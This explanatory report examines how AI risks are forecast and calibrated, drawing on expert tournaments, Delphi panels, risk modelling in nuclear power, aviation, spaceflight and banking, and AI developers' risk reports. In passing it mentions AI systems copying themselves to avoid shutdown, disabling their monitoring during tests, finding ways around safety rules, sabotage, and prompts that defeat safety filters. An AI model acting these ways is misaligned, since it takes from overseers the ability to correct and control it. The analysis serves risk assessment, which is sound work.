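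Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

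The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Their success is little evidence that they can predict catastrophes, because a rule that nothing changes will always predict that humanity survives, and it will be right every time until an extinction occurs.

Short-run accuracy did not show whose long-run estimates to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. With so few questions, the analysis could have missed a weak relationship, but the results currently give no basis for choosing between 0.38% and 3%.

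Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Professional forecasters and AI experts both expected too little progress. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, while superforecasters still guessed too low. Feedback can therefore help some forecasters on questions of this kind.

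### Sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023, the institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about existential risk from AI, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. After eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how much experts typically differ.

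The disagreement between sceptics and people concerned about AI risk does not seem to come from misunderstanding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and that each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The two sides also have fairly similar expectations for the near future. Participants searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the two sides by about 1.2 points, or 5%. This makes it harder to validate long-run estimates by scoring short-run ones, because both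 sides could forecast 2030 equally well and still disagree about extinction.

Much of the disagreement is about speed. Both sides saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%, although these outcomes also included large falls in population or well-being.

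Estimates also depend on people's general outlook. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics, which suggests that their answers partly reflected how dangerous they think the world is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read them.

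### Forecasts since 2025

Newer panels ask questions more often and get answers sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), a project of the same institute, surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month. In August and September 2025, it asked for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

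Within 15 months, AI had solved, or done much to solve, two of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The next day, the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

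Events with a 10% chance should sometimes happen, so one surprising outcome doesn't prove that the panel was badly calibrated. It is stronger evidence when combined with the other cases in which forecasters have underestimated AI. The wording of the question may also have lowered the estimates. Some panellists pointed out that a prize requires at least two years of scrutiny after publication, so they may have been forecasting the award rather than the mathematical result.

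Faster progress than expected gives a developer reason to distrust a risk estimate that assumes slow progress, and to raise the upper end of its range for what next year's models will be able to do. It does not imply any particular increase in the probability of catastrophe. LEAP has also begun to repeat earlier questions, which lets researchers see whether panellists revise their forecasts as results come in. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the first repetition.

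### Training, discussion and test questions

Calibration training is the cheapest way to improve expert judgement. Trainees answer factual questions, state how confident they are, and see how often they were right. Someone whose "90% certain" ranges contain the answer only half the time learns to widen them. *Training for Calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes an experiment in which people completed 11 sessions of 200 questions each. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The gains carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others.

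Training also improves real forecasts. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of instruction improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in a geopolitical tournament. An AI developer's analysts would probably benefit similarly when they estimate next quarter's attack rates. But they cannot learn from training whether a future system will escape control. Superforecasters, who are better practised than almost anyone, underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.

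The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a procedure for collecting and combining a group's judgements. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate. The experts then see everyone's answers without names, discuss the reasons for the differences with a facilitator, and privately answer again. The facilitator averages the second answers. Private answers make it harder for a senior colleague to dominate, and the discussion reveals when two people have understood the question differently.

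*Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol with 76 participants, who estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and the second round improved on the first. Pooling probably also helps with near-term AI questions, because medians beat individuals in the 2022 tournament too. Discussion is less promising for long-term risks, because months of it achieved little in that tournament.

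Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst mixes the questions of interest with perhaps ten others from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. Suppose each expert gives a range for every test question and is 90% sure that the range contains the answer. One expert's ranges contain nine of the ten answers, and another's contain five. A well-calibrated expert would do as badly as the second only about once in 600 attempts, so the analyst would give the second expert little or no weight. Cooke's full method also rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can include the answer by giving a range from zero to infinity.

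*Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews 33 applications of the model. Weighting experts by their performance on test questions beat weighting them equally in all but one application when the same questions set the weights and measured the result. Reusing the questions favours performance weighting, but it also did better in most studies when the researchers set the weights with some questions and measured the result on others.

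An AI developer could apply Cooke's method to estimates for the stages of a cyberattack, using test questions about unpublished results from hacking exercises or phishing experiments. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated figures from experts as one obstacle to using Bayesian networks, and Cooke's method would help by identifying the better-calibrated experts. The method would do little to improve estimates of extinction risk, because accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions was unrelated to estimates of long-run risk. Weighting participants by that accuracy would therefore leave the combined long-run estimate roughly unchanged.

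### Language models as experts

The SaferAI researchers replaced human experts with a language model for most of their cyberattack scenarios. A developer considering the same approach needs to know how well such models forecast.

AI forecasting systems do very well on some tests. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presents a system that searches for news and combines several forecasts. On ForecastBench, a public benchmark, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the Brier scores as 0.108 for the system and 0.111 for the median superforecaster, but notes that the questions already had answers when the system made its forecasts. A search engine can return an article written after the event, and the system's developers found such leaks in 1.65% of search results.

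Tournaments on questions about future events avoid this problem. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked its professional forecasters a third of the questions it asked AI systems, and hid the professionals' answers from the systems. The professionals won, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. AI systems may catch up soon, but success on questions about petrol prices and temperature records would not show that a model can estimate how much AI helps a criminal.

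Asking a model to play ten different experts does not produce ten independent opinions, because they all come from the same training data. Averaging ten independent opinions would cut the typical error by 68%, but if the simulated experts' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging cuts it by only about 5%. The close agreement of such a panel could easily mislead a reader of the risk register.

Unlike human experts, language models can answer thousands of test questions in an afternoon, so a developer can easily measure their calibration and correct any consistent bias. This makes them good candidates for near-term estimates that people will soon check. For unprecedented harms, the developer would have no known outcomes to use in correcting the models' estimates.

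### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) estimated the severity of 24 AI risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

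The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations took no new measures against AI risks. The estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for concentration of power. With "pragmatic" measures, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 were at 5% or more.

These figures are far higher than the 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030 that the tournament's AI experts gave. Much of the difference comes from how catastrophe was defined. The tournament required about 800 million deaths, whereas the Delphi panel counted more than one million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion (about 0.1% of the world's yearly output), or comparable damage to rights, democracy, privacy or infrastructure. One example of catastrophic infrastructure damage was "multiple countries without power", which would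 describe the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent, and that a global loss of democracy might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The scale also had a gap between its "severe" level, which ended at a loss of $10 billion, and its "catastrophic" level, which began at $100 billion. An expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to choose between them.

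The response format may have raised the estimates further. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed that people who divide probability among listed categories bias their answers towards equal shares. With five levels, an equal share is 20%. An expert who believed the chance of catastrophe was 2%, but moved a quarter of the way towards that share, would answer 6.5%. This could help explain why even exposure to toxic content, one of the 24 risks, still had an estimated 5% chance of catastrophe.

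Saeri and colleagues reported averages, while the tournament reported medians. If eight experts say 2% and two say 50%, the average is 11.6% and the median is 2%. The panel disagreed most about how much weight to put on catastrophe, so its averages may be well above the typical member's estimate.

The estimates also depend on who answered. Saeri and colleagues tracked responses for two of their four recruitment channels, where 163 of 826 invited experts (20%) took part. Another channel was a public self-nomination form. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and only nine members worked at frontier AI companies. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the people who had chosen to work on a danger judged how serious it was. According to the supplement to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 163 experts claimed expertise in AI's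 lack of transparency but only 34 in environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%.

The ranking is not much more reliable than the percentages. The average severity of the top five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, and different people rated each one. Overreliance on AI came 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts could name their three greatest concerns. A government could reasonably use the study to see which risks experts take seriously, but not to decide that one of the top five deserves more money than another.

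The 18 figures also cannot be added up. If the risks were independent, a 10% chance for each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. If they all depended on the same few events, the chance could be as low as about 22%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this and warn against inferring that a catastrophe is likely.

The study describes its results as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The estimates will also be hard to score later, because each assumes a scenario and the "pragmatic" scenario was deliberately vague. In 2030, nobody will be able to say which set of forecasts to check. Five years without the predicted harms would be evidence against the panel's forecasts if the risks were independent, but would be unsurprising if they all depended on the same events.

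### Which AI estimates can be calibrated now

Whether a developer can calibrate an estimate depends mainly on how soon the outcome is known and how many similar cases there are. The table applies these two criteria to estimates the imaginary AI developer might need.

| Estimate | When the answer arrives | Can the firm calibrate it? |
|---|---|---|
| A new model's score on a hacking benchmark | At the next release | Yes |
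| Share of testers' attempts that get past the filters | Within weeks | Yes |
| Share of employees who click on phishing messages written by the model | After an experiment | Yes |
| Number of ransomware attacks that used the model | After a year, with many cases undetected | Partly |
| A 1% yearly chance of a severe accident | After about 300 comparable years of operation | Not yet |
| Loss of control or extinction by 2100 | Too late to be useful | No |

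For the first three rows, a modest number of forecasts can expose a serious problem. Suppose that in one year the firm forecasts 40 unrelated events, gives each a 10% chance, and ten happen. If its forecasts were well calibrated, ten or more would happen only about once in 200 such years. The firm should then raise its estimates, including those in the risk register that rely on the same analysts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, with a record of which types of forecaster do best.

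Good forecasts of each stage do not guarantee a good estimate of total harm, because the stages may be correlated and the risk model may omit a route to harm. For ransomware, the firm can compare its estimate of the total with later losses. For loss of control, it can instead score forecasts of early signs, such as how often an AI model will try to disable its monitoring during tests. Those forecasts would help the firm decide when to tighten its safeguards, even though the best question of this kind in the 2023 study was expected to close only a twentieth of the gap between sceptics and the concerned.

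## Has formal risk management worked in other fields?

Nuclear engineers and aircraft designers also had to estimate the risk of disasters they had rarely or never seen, and both industries are much safer than they were fifty years ago. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call risk modelling "part of the explanation" for such gains. They describe how five industries use risk models but do not test whether the models caused the improvement. Over the same period, the nuclear and aviation industries also got better equipment, stricter rules and better-trained crews, and learned from past accidents. Nobody can observe how safety would have changed without the models, so the best available evidence is how accurate they were and what people did with them.

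Touzet and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of safety analysis. In a deterministic analysis, engineers pick a severe accident, such as a burst coolant pipe, and check whether the plant would survive it even if a safety system failed at the same time. The plant passes or fails, and nobody estimates how likely the accident is. In a probabilistic analysis, engineers list as many routes to an accident as they can and estimate the likelihood of each. All five industries combine the two, so we can't tell from their safety records how much estimating probabilities contributed.

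### Nuclear power

Before the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, American officials had little idea how likely a serious reactor accident was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes one estimate from the 1960s of at most one major accident in 500 years of reactor operation, and another that ranged from one in 100 million years to one in 10 quadrillion. Many officials assumed one in a million. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, commissioned the study partly to reassure the public. In May 1973 the study's leader, the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, gave the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million, before his team had done much of the analysis.

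The team then built logical diagrams called fault trees. The draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, almost 60 times higher than Rasmussen's first figure. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disable several systems at once, rather than from the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. The result contradicted what the study's sponsors hoped for and what its leader expected, which is good evidence that building a risk model can teach people something.

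The study's estimates of its own uncertainty were weaker. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that their error ranges were "greatly understated". The data were often sparse, the study team could not properly quantify common causes of failure, and some of its statistical methods were questionable. The industry's Electric Power Research Institute disagreed. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which defends the institute's findings, argues that the study's results were too optimistic by less than a factor of four, if at all, and were probably too pessimistic.

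The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation in 1975, accepted the Lewis group's findings in a policy statement, NRC (1979). It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It still allowed its staff to use the method to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not to estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail unless they had adequate data.

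Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Because they thought the system held too much water, they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had not reduced the cooling.

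The Reactor Safety Study had shown that small leaks like this one were much more likely than large ones and could have the same consequences. But the regulator had not used the study systematically when it reviewed designs. The President's Commission concluded that the industry should have expected such an accident within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had run. That conclusion fits small leaks better than core melts, because a core-melt rate of 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year implies only about a 2% chance of one in 400 reactor-years.

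Ordinary incident investigation also produced a warning before Three Mile Island. In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote that the core could have been damaged if the plant had been running at full power, but nobody passed the lesson on to other plants. Fault tree analysis and incident investigation had therefore both worked, at least in finding the weak point, but the regulator and the manufacturer used the results poorly.

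### Predicted and observed core damage

Forty more years of operation allow a rough check on the probabilities. The table combines accident counts and industry estimates from *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) with figures from a 2016 NRC report.

| Source of estimate | Core-damage accidents per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Industry models of three newer reactor designs | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1.4 million |
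| Recent models of operating US plants | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| US experience (one accident) | 1 in 3,840 |
| World experience to 2012 (eight accidents) | 1 in 1,900 |

Even at the highest rate for the newer designs, the world's 15,247 reactor-years should have produced about 0.01 accidents rather than eight. Raju concludes that such rates are not credible, even if reactor safety has improved exponentially over time. But none of the eight accidents happened in the newer designs, which have hardly any operating history, so the record cannot test their rates directly. It still gives strong grounds for distrusting a claim of one in a million.

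The NRC objects that worldwide counts treat all reactors as identical, despite large differences between countries and the many changes owners made after each accident. Comparing American models with American experience is fairer. The models' average estimate is about 1 accident per 20,000 reactor-years, which implies a 17% chance of at least one accident in the 3,840 reactor-years of American experience. The one accident that occurred is compatible with the models, but also with a rate several times higher. The NRC's calculation from that accident gives a range of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year. After decades of operation, the industry has still had too few accidents to calibrate the models' estimates of the total accident rate.

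Formal risk management can produce calibrated failure rates for individual components. The NRC compared analysts' assumed failure rates for selected components with operating records and found them generally consistent. The larger errors come from how failures combine and from scenarios that nobody included. At the Fukushima plant in Japan, the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing 12 in the same year would be roughly 1 in 100 billion.

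Analysts have often added a missing scenario to their models only after an accident revealed it. For example, they began to model fires in detail after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. They have found some other gaps through their own studies. A French study around 1990 showed that a reactor could be about as dangerous during a shutdown as at full power, and American regulators then commissioned similar work.

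The strongest support for Touzet and colleagues' claim is that owners changed their plants because of the models' results. Estimated risk for the whole American fleet fell from about one core-damage accident per century in the mid-1990s to one every two centuries by 2016. The NRC attributes this partly to changes at the plants and partly to changes in the models, so the fall in real risk may have been smaller. The NRC never bases a decision on a risk estimate alone. It also requires safety margins and several layers of protection, which guard against errors in the estimate.

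### Aviation

The aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues hold up as an example for AI, comes from a simple calculation. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains that there were about four accidents per million flight hours in the 1970s, and that aircraft systems accounted for roughly a tenth of them, or four per ten million hours. To improve on this, regulators chose a limit of one per ten million hours for all systems together. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 potential failures that could destroy it and divided the limit equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

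Nobody can test a component for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers test parts that fail often enough to observe, then combine the failure rates. Suppose a control unit fails once in 100,000 hours. If an aircraft has two units that fail independently, and the crew notices any failure at once, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, well within the target of once in a billion.

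The calculation changes if the backup can fail without anyone noticing. If mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, there is about a 0.5% chance that it is already broken when the main unit fails. The aircraft then loses both units about once in 20 million hours, which is 50 times the permitted rate. With a check every 10 hours, the rate falls to once in 2 billion hours. This is why regulators can make certain maintenance checks a condition of an aircraft's approval.

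The rules also limit how much anyone has to trust the probability calculations. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) told designers to assume that any single component could fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to make sure the aircraft could still land safely. In the current edition, *AC 25.1309-1B*, several failures count as one unless the designer can show that they are independent. Most AI risk models start by assuming that failures are independent.

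The FAA began assigning numerical probabilities to system failures in 1982, to "supplement, not replace" engineering judgement. It does not require a probability when nobody could estimate one well. For example, evacuations have too many possible causes for anyone to calculate how often the emergency exits and lighting will fail when needed, so the agency requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

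Aviation also has unusually rich data. Airlines record faults across thousands of similar aircraft, investigators publish the causes of accidents, and since 1976 American pilots and controllers have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. A wrong estimate for a common component soon shows up in these records. But the accident rate for jet airliners dropped steeply in the 1960s, before the FAA assigned any probabilities, so the probabilities cannot have caused that drop.

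The Boeing 737 MAX shows how formal risk management can fail. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor, and assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds. In October 2018 a crew in Indonesia did not, and everyone on board died. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of about 45 years. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Less than five months after the first crash, a second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll to 346. The original assessment failed because it relied on a wrong assumption about how pilots would react. The FAA's later estimate was high enough to justify grounding the fleet, but the agency did not do so after the first crash.

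The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, created after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, is a counterexample to the idea that safety requires probabilities. Touzet and colleagues explain that inspectors certify a submarine only on verifiable evidence, such as test results and records of where each part came from. They do not accept probability estimates, because nobody can verify them. Separate groups control the design, the materials, and the building and testing, so they can check each other. According to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, the navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which had not been certified under the programme. Submarine design also improved in other ways, but the contrast is at least as striking as any of the evidence for probabilistic modelling.

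### The space shuttle

The shuttle Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight, in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

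NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before the programme ended in 2011. The chance of losing at least two was 39% if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, and about one in a million if the managers' figure was right.

The managers had not calculated their figure from experience. Feynman reported that about 1 in 25 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, and a safety official who allowed for better parts and inspections still estimated a failure rate of 1 in 50 to 1 in 100. NASA had turned away from numerical risk assessment after discouraging results during the Apollo programme, and relied mainly on lists of critical components. Challenger is poor evidence against probabilistic methods because NASA had hardly used them.

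Better use of existing data might have stopped the Challenger launch. Earlier flights had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the manufacturer's engineers advised against launching in the forecast cold. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley fitted a simple model to data from those flights. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic seal failure at the launch temperature of 31°F (about −1°C), compared with about 2% at 60°F.

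NASA adopted probabilistic risk assessment after the accident, but this did not prevent the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Insulating foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see such strikes as a maintenance problem. When foam struck Columbia's wing during launch, managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage.

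### Banks before 2008

Banks had more data than any of these engineers, and most large banks used it to calculate value-at-risk. A one-day value-at-risk of $10 million at 99% confidence means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. The figure doesn't measure how much more the bank could lose on that day. The table shows two imaginary portfolios, each of which breaks even on all other days.

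| Portfolio | Value-at-risk (99%) | Average loss in the worst 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of losing $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 0.5% chance of losing $1 billion | $0 | $500 million |

A trader with a value-at-risk limit could hold the second portfolio without using any of that limit. This fault in the method gets worse when managers reward traders for staying within the limit.

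The inputs were also flawed. The Swiss bank UBS lost about $19 billion on American mortgage investments in 2007. In its 2008 report to shareholders, the bank explained that its models had relied on high credit ratings and about five years of price history, when American house prices had mostly risen. The models also treated some very large holdings as almost risk-free because the bank had insured them against the first few per cent of losses. In 2007 the bank's daily trading losses exceeded its value-at-risk on 29 days, when two or three would have been normal.

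Banks could compare their forecasts with results every day, but this frequent feedback was not enough because it came from ordinary days. Banks learned very little about a collapse in the housing market from years of accurately forecasting small losses, and that record may have made them too confident. International regulators have since replaced value-at-risk with the average loss in the worst cases for setting capital requirements on trading. They also require stress tests, in which a bank has to show that it would survive a specified crisis, however unlikely.

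Some banks managed the same risks better. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, for example by whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses during it. More cautious banks may also have been more likely to appoint a powerful risk officer, so the study cannot prove that the officer caused the better results.

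### Ordinary firms and IT projects

Catastrophes are too rare to show whether formal risk management is usually worthwhile, but thousands of firms practise it. Many use enterprise risk management, which manages all of a firm's risks in one programme. Robert Hoyt and Andre Liebenberg's *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (2011) compared 117 American insurers between 1998 and 2005, using company reports and news stories to identify those with such a programme. Adopters were worth about 20% more, measured by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its assets.

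Better-run firms may be more likely to adopt enterprise risk management. Suppose half of all firms are well run and have a ratio of 1.4, while the rest have a ratio of 1.0. Three-quarters of the well-run firms adopt it, but only a quarter of the others do. Adopters will then average 1.3 and non-adopters 1.1, a gap of 18%, even if the programme has no effect. Hoyt and Liebenberg tried to correct for this by modelling the decision to adopt together with the firm's value, but this works only if the model includes whatever made the better firms adopt.

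Other studies found less benefit. Michael McShane, Anil Nair and Elzotbek Rustambekov (2011) used ratings from the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's to compare the quality of insurers' risk management programmes, not just whether they had one. Insurers with better traditional risk management were worth more, but those that had gone on to full enterprise risk management showed no further gain in value. Donald Pagach and Richard Warr (2010) followed firms before and after they hired a chief risk officer and found little change in performance. Philip Bromiley and colleagues noted in a 2015 review that researchers did not agree on how to define or measure enterprise risk management, which may explain some of the conflicting results.

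Evidence from IT projects is also weak. Karel de Bakker, Albert Boonstra and Hans Wortmann (2010) reviewed studies published between 1997 and 2009 on whether risk management makes such projects more successful. They gave no overall effect size. They concluded that much of the evidence was anecdotal and that many researchers had assumed the process worked as the textbooks describe. Their later interviews with people from seven software projects suggested that risk management helped mainly by getting people to discuss what could go wrong, which gave them a shared view of the project and made them more willing to act. They then ran an experiment with 53 small project groups, which avoided the problem of better-run teams choosing to use the process. Groups that worked through a list of risks before they started did better. However, the task was short and simple, so the result supports a brief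 discussion of risks more than a large register with scores.

Comparisons of firms that deploy AI will have the same problem, because a firm that manages its AI risks carefully probably also has better engineers and more money. A legal threshold can sometimes help. For example, researchers could in principle compare developers just above California's $500 million revenue line with those just below it, but there are currently far too few frontier developers for this to work.

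### Which conditions for success does AI meet?

Four conditions recur in the cases that went well, and at least one was missing or ineffective in each failure.

| Condition | Evidence from other fields | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent feedback | Airlines learn quickly about faulty parts; banks learned only about ordinary days | Yes for common misuse and errors, no for catastrophes |
| Testable components | Failure rates for reactor and aircraft parts largely match experience | Partly: filters and access controls, but not the parts of a model |
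| Independent inspection | SUBSAFE separates the people who build from the people who check | Partly: outside testers usually depend on the developer for access |
| Authority to stop | Managers overruled the engineers before Challenger; the FAA left the 737 MAX flying | Yes for models on the developer's servers, no for copies that others have downloaded |

Independent inspection has the best evidence behind it. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety regulator had randomly selected for inspection with similar eligible workplaces that were not selected. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Because the selection was random, better-run firms inviting inspectors in can't explain the difference. However, these inspectors could look for known hazards such as unguarded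 machines, and nobody has an equally reliable list of what to look for in an AI model.

The lack of testable components is the hardest gap to close. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers train a model on data instead of assembling it from parts they understand and can evaluate separately, and that it can gain abilities nobody planned. Unlike a valve, a model may also find ways around a safety rule. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI systems whose safety developers could prove. Until that research succeeds, developers cannot evaluate a model's parts separately, as an aircraft designer can with two control units.

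Developers can do something similar for the safeguards around a model. Suppose an input filter and an output filter each miss 1% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, only 1 dangerous request in 10,000 gets past both, but one clever phrasing might defeat both. Under the aviation rule, the developer would claim a 1% failure rate for the pair until joint tests supported a lower one. The developer would also repeat the tests often, since attackers keep looking for new phrasings and a filter may stop working without anyone noticing.

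## Do risk reports change decisions at AI developers?

Repeated tests of a filter reduce risk only if the developer acts on the results. Some developers now publish risk reports, in which they make a case for how large the risks from their models are. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes long reports, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed parts of them. Anthropic's reports are therefore the best available test of whether writing risk reports affects what a developer does.

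A risk report resembles a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Britain, an offshore oil platform cannot operate until regulators have accepted its safety case. Unlike that of a safety case, the conclusion of a risk report can be that the risk is high. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) tested the format on the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that harmful actions by the models themselves would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

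Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. It covers all of the company's models, including those that only staff can use. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage by AI models and from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated new types of these weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

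Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", partly because staying in business lets it do other beneficial things. The summary does not give the minimum rating that would reverse that conclusion, so readers cannot tell whether the assessment could have changed the decision.

### The argument in the August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August runs to 186 pages and covers the models the company had by 15 July. Its most formal section concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues ends its developers did not intend. Anthropic divides the total risk into five parts:

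total risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment + unlisted pathways + deliberately engineered misalignment

Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in most situations, while context-dependent misalignment would affect it only in some. For each of the first three parts, Anthropic multiplies the chance that the misalignment exists, the harm it would do if nobody stopped it, and the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. It rates each factor in words and supports the ratings with numbered claims.

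| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if unchecked | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because staff have observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

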